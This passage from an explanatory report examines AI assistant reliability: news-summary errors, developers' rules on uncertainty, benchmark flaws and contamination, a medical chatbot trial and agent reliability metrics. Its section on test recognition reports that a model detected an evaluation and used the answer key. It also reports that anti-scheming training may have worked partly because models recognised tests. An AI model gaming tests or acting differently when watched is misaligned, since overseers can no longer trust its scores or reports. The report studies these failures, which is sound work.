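The last change reduced coverage, and Google still limits where the summaries appear. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google turns them off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. Leaving out summaries of breaking stories is sensible because reliable pages are scarce in the first hours.

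Apple's notification summaries contained errors even though the software had the right text. The iPhone feature combined several notifications into one short summary. In December 2024, its summary of BBC News alerts said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC had never reported that he had. After the BBC complained, Apple at first promised to label summaries more clearly. In January 2025, after more false headlines, it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics.

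A safer alternative to Apple's feature was to show the original headlines, which already fitted on the screen. An "I don't know" button wouldn't have helped, because users hadn't asked the feature a question. The feature saved readers a few seconds at most, while a mistake put a false report under a news organisation's name.

### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should handle uncertainty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's notes on the two later updates don't mention any change to the ranking.

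The ranking adds hedging to the choice between answering and declining that Chow analysed. Suppose a plain correct answer is worth 10 points, a hedged correct answer 9, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −9 and a plain wrong answer −18. An assistant with accurate confidence should then decline if it is less than 50% sure, hedge between 50% and 90%, and answer plainly above that. For a question about a drug dose, where any wrong answer is much worse, we might lower the values of hedged and plain wrong answers to −36 and −45. The assistant should then decline below 80%, hedge between 80% and 90%, and still answer plainly above 90%.

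Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how often ChatGPT should decline. The company offers a little more guidance in its rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and be more careful when a mistake could cause serious harm.

The examples show that OpenAI doesn't consider declining to answer safe by default. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Guessing that it is ibuprofen and replying "I can't answer that" both violate the rules. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. In another example, the user asks a hard maths problem. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is "This question is too hard for me." If the model tries several approaches and admits that none worked, OpenAI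 considers the response to have only "minor issues".

The document also favors useful action when a request is ambiguous. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, say so, and offer to switch to another Rochester. It should stop to ask only when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. This makes the product more responsive, and it is reliable enough as long as the user can see the assumption and correct it easily.

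The rule on uncertainty is also easier to override than the one on sycophancy. OpenAI classes the uncertainty rule as a "guideline", which context can override without anyone saying so. The rule against sycophancy is a stronger default that users or outside developers have to override explicitly. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models and asks for short, decisive replies might get fewer warnings about uncertainty than it realises.

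Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe. Someone who gets no useful reply about a symptom may go without information they need, and Anthropic treats that as a drawback even when the risk of answering justifies withholding the information. For requests that could be harmful, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group.

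This argument holds when the question is harmless and the model knows the answer, because a refusal then protects nobody. It applies much less well to abstention, where the model's answer may be wrong. If a model names the right drug 30% of the time, declining to answer withholds 30 right answers and prevents 70 wrong ones for every hundred people who ask. Developers who try to reduce needless refusals therefore have to check that they aren't also removing justified expressions of doubt.

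Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour but acknowledges that it is partly a target.

### Users notice refusals more easily than errors

Users notice immediately when a product doesn't answer, but they may never find out that an answer was wrong. This gives a developer a reason to prefer a product that guesses, even if nobody at the company wants more errors.

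The Reuters Institute's survey suggests that people are attracted to chatbots that answer quickly and take any question. About 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Of these users, 39% said AI is faster than other ways of getting news, and 35% liked feeling that they could get an answer to any question. A product that declined more questions would lose some of that second appeal.

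Among respondents who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of other respondents and 20% overall. In the UK, only 6% trust chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, though experience is a poor guide if they don't discover most errors. Alternatively, people who already trusted chatbots may have been more willing to try them.

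Users could discover more errors by opening the sources. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% of people in those places use chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users say they click through always or often, and some of them probably overstate it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% next to the 44% of users who trust chatbots, which makes it look as if only one user in 25 clicks through regularly, because it doesn't account for the respondents who never use chatbots for news.

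The Decoder reports that 44% of the chatbot users who click do so to verify facts. If that share also holds for frequent clickers, only about a fifth of all chatbot news users often click and give checking as a reason. People can verify Google's AI summaries by looking at the sources, as the company argues in a legal dispute, but most apparently don't do so regularly.

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported lower figures from a British study by the polling company Ipsos. In that study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Ipsos did the study for a publishers' trade body, whose members lose money when people don't click. Ipsos also asked people what they would do, so the results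 can't show how often they actually check.

The invented assistants from the start of this report illustrate how this affects an A/B test. Out of 100 questions, the cautious one declines 40 and gets 15 wrong, while the guessing one declines 10 and gets 35 wrong. If users complain about every declined question and every error they notice, and they notice one error in five, the cautious version gets 43 complaints and the guessing version gets 17.

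If a wrong answer is twice as bad as no answer, the cautious version is the better product, with a total harm of 70 compared with 80 for the other version. But judged by complaints, it would look better only if each error that users noticed counted more than 7.5 times as much as a refusal. A developer who relied on the A/B test would therefore release the worse version.

Public embarrassment pushes developers toward reliability. Google and Apple both changed their products after false answers became news, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people share screenshots of advice to put glue on pizza because it is obviously absurd. Public pressure does much less to correct plausible errors, such as a misstated pension rule. Business customers can help more, because a hospital or law firm can check a sample of answers before it buys.

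### Competition and time for testing

Developers also adjust their products to compete on speed and ease of use. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning in January 2026, it explained that it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It said that such changes come from continuing experiments on the balance between speed and answer quality. Its notes on the change don't show how much accuracy the shorter setting lost, so we can't judge whether the company chose well. Two months later, it advertised GPT-5.3 Instant as more accurate and less prone to unnecessary caveats. Those goals are compatible if the removed caveats gave readers no useful information.

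Developers can also offer speed and reliability as separate products. In 2025, OpenAI recommended its slower o3-pro model for hard questions where "reliability matters more than speed". In its tests, OpenAI counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. Paying customers can choose between speed and reliability, but free users have fewer choices.

OpenAI seems to expect companies to lose business if their AI products are too cautious. In its Model Spec, OpenAI says it gives companies that build on its models wide freedom to set their own rules, because those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This is only a prediction about its customers, but the same pressure presumably applies to OpenAI.

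The clearest report that competition has shortened testing concerns severe risks. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its process more efficient, partly through automated tests.

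A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if software does the same work faster. The report doesn't show that rushed testing produced more factual errors, and OpenAI doesn't blame a lack of time for the GPT-4o failure. Running the same offline tests for more days would not have revealed the flattery, because none of them measured it.

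## Can benchmark scores rise without reliability rising?

More testing helps a developer only if better scores mean a better product, and they don't always. A model can score higher because it has learned more, even if it still gives confident answers when it lacks the information. Its score can also rise because the test answers were in its training data, or because it behaves better when it detects a test. Even when the average score improves, the model can still fail unpredictably.

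The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evaluation gap". It concludes that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The experts blame outdated tests, narrow tasks and contamination, which means training a model on the questions used to test it. Most developers don't track or disclose contamination. The review covers evidence from before December 2025, but audits from 2026 have mostly supported its conclusion.

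### What the tests ask

Most headline benchmarks for factual accuracy consist of short questions with known answers. The tests that developers report under "safety" are more varied. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines many of them, including four in the table below. The coding item is shortened from a real one, and the others are illustrations in the style of each test.

| Test | Sample item | What raises the score |
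|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | In which year did a certain bridge open? | Giving the right year |
| TruthfulQA | Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | Picking the true option over the popular myth |
| BBQ | A man and his grandfather were in a phone shop. Who couldn't use the phone? | Answering that there isn't enough information |
| HarmBench | Write an email that tricks someone into revealing a password | Refusing, even when extra text tries to defeat the refusal |
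| WMDP | A multiple-choice question whose answer could help someone make a biological weapon | Getting it wrong |
| SWE-bench Verified | Stop a login function from querying the database when the username is missing | Writing a fix that passes hidden tests |

Some of these scores mean little by themselves. A program that refused every request would get full marks on HarmBench, and a model that knew no biology would look very safe on WMDP. A developer has to show that the model is still useful before either result counts as progress.

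### When a safety score follows general ability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether safety tests measure anything that ordinary tests of ability don't. Their method has four steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects like maths, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
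3. They scored the models on each safety test, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. They calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on ability and their ranking on safety. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Safety test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (knowledge of moral norms) | 0.82 |
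| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| HarmBench, with attacks written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. TruthfulQA therefore ranked these models almost as a general exam would. A developer could train a larger model, do nothing specific about truthfulness, and present the higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". In one of their examples, Google DeepMind measured safety with the BBQ questions whose answers are in the text, although these mostly test reading comprehension.

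A model that repeats fewer myths about arthritis helps the person asking, whether the improvement came from a safety team or more computing power. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with which research deserves credit and funding as safety work, so a high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability doesn't show that an improvement is fake.

The score can still mislead a buyer who takes it as a measure of overall safety. The more capable models in this group repeated fewer falsehoods, but they were also more sycophantic and had more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests for. A truthfulness score that rises with knowledge also doesn't show whether a model presents guesses as fact when it lacks the knowledge to answer, as GPT-5.5 did on AA-Omniscience.

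With 26 models, chance alone could easily produce a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39, so the correlations for HarmBench and the harder BBQ questions may not reflect a real relationship. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large. Small models do badly at nearly everything, which strengthens the correlations, and the pattern among today's leading models could be quite different.

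Later evidence suggests that developers can change these relationships. Anthropic reported a drop in sycophancy for Claude Opus 4.7, contrary to the 2024 pattern. In tests of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and compliance with rules generally improved in larger models, but that smaller models were often at least as consistent. These findings fit Ren and colleagues' advice to remeasure the correlations as training methods change.

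### Flawed questions and leaked answers

Coding tests should be easier to mark than questions about the news, because a program can check the result. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers then fixed. The model gets the report and the old code and has to write a fix that passes all of the hidden tests, which check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken.

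OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

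In one report, for example, someone asked for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer happened to create. A model that solved the problem using a different function name would fail.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, so a skilled programmer who had never seen the original fixes might struggle to score much above 84%. Models were already close to that limit, as the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. One way to score higher was to remember the original fixes.

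OpenAI found signs that models had memorized them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included a note that the option had probably appeared in a particular version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the test, with up to 15 turns for each problem. All three reproduced details of at least some fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited one fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed too much in other cases, so OpenAI used a separate model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

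The audit doesn't show how many points came from memory. Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the reported score could be too high or too low. Together, the two problems make a small gain near the top very hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the test by the independent evaluator Epoch AI, now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by humans then found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review.

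If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, but a model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587. At least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because the hidden tests checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks. It is the most worrying flaw for users because an incomplete fix gets the same credit as a finished one. Much of the rise from 23.3% probably reflects real improvement, since it is far larger than broken tasks could explain. But a developer would learn very little from comparing two models that score 78% and 80%.

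### Models that can recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so test results may be a poor measure of how models usually behave. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. They gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation seemed to have developed naturally.

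The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

Part of the models' ability to tell tests from real use may be shallow. The test transcripts included many short questions and answers, while a larger share of the real ones were coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well by treating anything that looked like a quiz as a test. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results also don't show how often a model considers unprompted that it might be in a test, or whether it then behaves differently.

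*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The paper also describes a case where recognition clearly affected the answers. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was probably being tested. It then identified the test, found the answer key and used it. Those answers would have raised its score without showing any skill at ordinary research.

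In joint work with the testing organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI trained models to take fewer hidden actions against their instructions. The training reduced these actions in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, hidden actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

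An average score can't reveal a difference like this. Suppose a regulator allows a certain kind of bad behaviour in at most 10% of cases. A model that misbehaves in 5% of tests passes, even if it misbehaves in 25% of real conversations. Running the same tests a thousand more times would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites research suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The risk probably depends on what the test measures. Recognising a quiz won't help a model recall a bridge's opening date, but it can lead the model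 to answer more carefully, admit doubts more honestly or flatter less.

Developers have responded by reporting how often their models mention being tested and by looking for internal signs of test recognition that the models don't put into words. Anthropic and others have also adjusted those internal signals and rerun the tests, and in some cases the models' behaviour changed. Researchers have also tried to make tests more realistic, for example by having the new model rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't remove every clue, because the style of the model that wrote the earlier replies still affects how test-like the conversation seems. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

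Tests can also misrepresent ordinary use when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that scores on its sycophancy measure differed by 24 percentage points between prompts written as questions and prompts written as statements. A test made up only of questions would miss how a model responds to a statement such as "I'm sure this mole is nothing."

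### What an average hides

Suppose an assistant books a trip in ten steps, such as finding a flight, entering the passenger's name and reserving a hotel. It gets each step right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and any one of them spoils the trip. Its chance of getting the whole trip right is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a system that scores 90% on a test of single steps would complete only about a third of its trips correctly. It would need about 99% accuracy on each step to get nine trips in ten right. However, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 95%, a seemingly small gain on a benchmark, increases the share of correct trips from 35% to 60%.

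The result changes if the errors are correlated. In every row of the next table, the assistant gets 90% of its steps right.

| How the errors fall | Trips completely right |
|---|---|
| Independently, at any step | 35% |
| Mostly on hard trips: 99% of steps right on four trips in five, 54% on the fifth | 72% |
| All on the same trips: one trip in ten goes wrong at every step | 90% |
| Spread out evenly: exactly one error on every trip | 0% |

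Real errors probably cluster to some extent. An assistant that misreads the destination will book the wrong flight, hotel and airport taxi, but the first mistake has already spoiled the trip, so the others make no difference by this measure. Clustering also helps users if they can tell which trips are hard, because they can book those themselves. An assistant that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better than any of these figures.

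Running the same task several times raises a similar problem. If an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, then in five independent attempts it will succeed at least once 99% of the time and all five times 8% of the time. A developer could truthfully report 99%, 60% or 8%. Another agent might always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Its average would also be 60%, but its users would soon learn which tasks it can do.

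Rabanser and colleagues tested for this difference by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The GAIA tasks required web browsing and work with files, and the τ-bench tasks simulated an airline's customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although they handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding.

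Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer models were better calibrated on both tests and broke fewer of the airline's rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. However, on GAIA the models got no better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, and some of the newest did worse. A model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

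The small overall gain may slightly overstate the improvement in reliability, because some of it could reflect higher accuracy. A third of the overall reliability score comes from the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's confidence and the result. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence has a score of 0.24, which is worse. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes only from accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between language models' Brier scores and their accuracy.

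The study covers a narrow range of work. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, and tested each set of tasks with only one type of agent software. Different agent software might have made the same models more consistent. The results are still good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at very different rates.

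### What benchmarks get right

Rising benchmark scores have also reflected real progress. Scores on maths tests rose sharply when developers introduced models that reason at length. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified was at first a strong signal of progress, and the audits mainly cast doubt on what later gains meant.

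Scores on different tests of ability are also correlated, so a model that does well on one will usually do well on the others. Ren and colleagues could summarise 71% of the variation across 12 tests with a single number. This would be unlikely if each score mostly reflected flaws in that test or leaked questions. But the correlation concerns what models can do at their best, and it is much weaker evidence of whether they will do it every time.

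Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert review. The review itself adds that current methods don't reduce failures to the level many high-stakes settings require.

A bad score is often easier to interpret than a good one. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in a test, it has shown that it can make that mistake, whether or not it recognised the test. The tester can't tell from a correct answer whether the model would also give the right dose with different wording, on another day or for a real patient. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly say that a test can show that a model is capable of something even when it can't show how often the model does it in ordinary use.

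Comparing products fairly requires shared tests. If one company reported 92% accuracy for its assistant and a competitor reported 88%, each based on its own customers' questions, the difference might come entirely from the questions. A shared test also lets outsiders check a company's claims. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the centre reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. Reproducing the results confirms the score, but not that every task in the test was sound.

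Testers who keep the same public questions for years can compare models over time, but the answers may end up in the training data. Writing new questions for each round, as NewsGuard does, makes leaks less likely, but a harder set can make a product seem to have gotten worse. Keeping a fixed set secret partly avoids both problems, but then outsiders can't inspect the questions for the kind of flaws that OpenAI found. One practical compromise is to reuse some private questions in every round and add new ones, so that testers can check whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the questions.

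## What do studies of real use show?

Most benchmarks give a model a complete question and grade its reply. In real use, people leave out details, reword their questions and decide what to do with the answer. Some of the most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine, where researchers gave the same cases to chatbots alone and to members of the public using those chatbots.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

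*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

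The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, for a total of 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

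| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also more likely to name one of the more serious conditions.

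The chatbots made people worse at working out what might be wrong but made no clear difference to their decisions about where to go for help, which probably matter more to a patient. Across all the groups, 43% of those decisions were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Comparing chatbot users with the models alone is a little unfair to the users. The models received the whole scenario in the doctors' words, while users had to retell it. A response also counted as right if it named at least one relevant condition, which favored long lists, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group had the same task and scoring rule, so these differences can't explain why it did better than the chatbot users.

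### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The chatbot mentioned at least one in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The success rate therefore fell from about 95% to 69% when the model had to rely on a person's description, and to less than 35% when the person wrote down an answer. About half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer, or more than that if some people named one without the chatbot's help.

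The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to understand the first drop. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused too much on a minor detail, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

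In the most dangerous example, two users sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One chatbot correctly told its user to get emergency care, while the other told its user to lie down in a dark room. Both users had described the symptoms, so missing information doesn't explain the second answer. A benchmark that included the question only once would have missed the inconsistency.

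The second drop happened when users chose among suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

This is a hard choice for someone without medical training, and the chatbots could have made it easier by explaining which possibilities were most likely or most urgent. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That would be a good reason if the chatbot's tone matched its accuracy, but users can't easily check whether it does.

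Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI working alone did better than doctors using it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model's help made doctors only marginally better at diagnosing cases. The doctors in the second study knew which symptoms mattered, so some of the difficulty must have been in deciding when to trust the AI over their own judgement.

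### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues tested whether a medical exam could reveal such failures before release. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's exam score with its users' success rate on each scenario, making 30 comparisons in all. The exam score was higher in all 30 for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing a course of action.

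Users' lower success rate matters more because the exam didn't reliably show which topics would cause them trouble. The two sets of results were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the users' answers were right.

The researchers also replaced the users with a language model that played the patient, a method developers like because it is cheap and easy to repeat. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

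The simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. How well simulated patients named conditions was unrelated to how well real people did. A simulation may still help find bugs, but a high score from simulated users is poor evidence that real users will do well.

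The trial is also limited because nobody taking part was ill and the models date from 2024. A person with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge would help little in this trial, because the models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given all the facts.

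### A stress test of health advice

HealthDay (2026) reported on an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. Of the 250 answers, they found 124 (49.6%) problematic, including 49 (19.6%) that were highly problematic.

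CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study in which researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, and people do ask about miracle diets and unproven cancer treatments. But it can't show how often a typical user gets a bad answer, for the same reason that audits of false news claims can't, so the headline is misleading if read as the error rate for ordinary medical questions.

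The products were also old by the time the results came out. The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, and PsyPost lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Current chatbots might do much better or have different weaknesses. Finding out would require asking them the same 50 questions and rating the answers by the same rules.

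### How to measure an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents without human users, but they varied the wording of instructions and other conditions, which also vary in real use. Their twelve measures cover the four parts of reliability.

| Part | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike; whether the agent takes the same kinds of action; whether it takes them in the same order; how much its costs and time vary |
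| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when instructions use different words |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates successes from failures; and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the consequences are when it does |

The robustness measures divide accuracy under the new conditions by ordinary accuracy. Suppose an agent cancels a subscription correctly 80% of the time when customers write "cancel my subscription" but 60% of the time when they write "end my plan". Its score for reworded instructions would be 0.75. An agent that was right 40% of the time with both wordings would score 1, despite being less accurate, because the score reflects only how much accuracy changes between conditions.

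The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing in for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate the safety score as

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity)

An agent that wrongly wiped a customer's records in 2% of tasks would score 0.98, even if each error were given the maximum severity of 1, though few companies would consider that agent nearly perfect.

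In the consistency tests, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Agents still produced different results on identical tasks, partly because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change one word and, with it, the text that follows. Across runs, the agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. This inconsistency could be a problem for a bank that has to explain how it approved each refund, even if the refunds are correct.

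### Has agents' reliability kept up with their accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy has risen faster than reliability. This is well supported, but the size of the difference depends on how it is measured. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer-service benchmark. Although both accounts agree that reliability has improved more slowly, Kahn's ratios are hard to reconcile with Rabanser and colleagues' paper, which found larger reliability gains on the customer-service benchmark than on the general one.

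Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' updated results page, gives scores for 15 agents. The table compares the least and most accurate of them.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
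| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tasks with no broken rules | 67% | 99% |

Accuracy differs by 63 percentage points, and reliability by only 16 points on a 100-point scale. But reliability had less room to improve, because even the weakest agent scored 69. The more accurate agent failed 76% fewer tasks, and its reliability score was about 52% closer to perfect. Measured this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than in the raw scores.

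Most of the difference in reliability comes from the Brier score, which improves when accuracy does. Consistency and robustness differ by only 0.05 each. The better agent still fails one task in five, and its stated confidence gives users almost no help in telling which tasks failed, because its discrimination is close to the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

The results on rule-breaking are more encouraging. The weakest agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks, and the most accurate did so in about one in a hundred. This difference fits the general fall in violations among newer models, though two agents are too few to show a trend.

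The tracker's latest update adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, and slightly more reliable on customer service tasks. On the general tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

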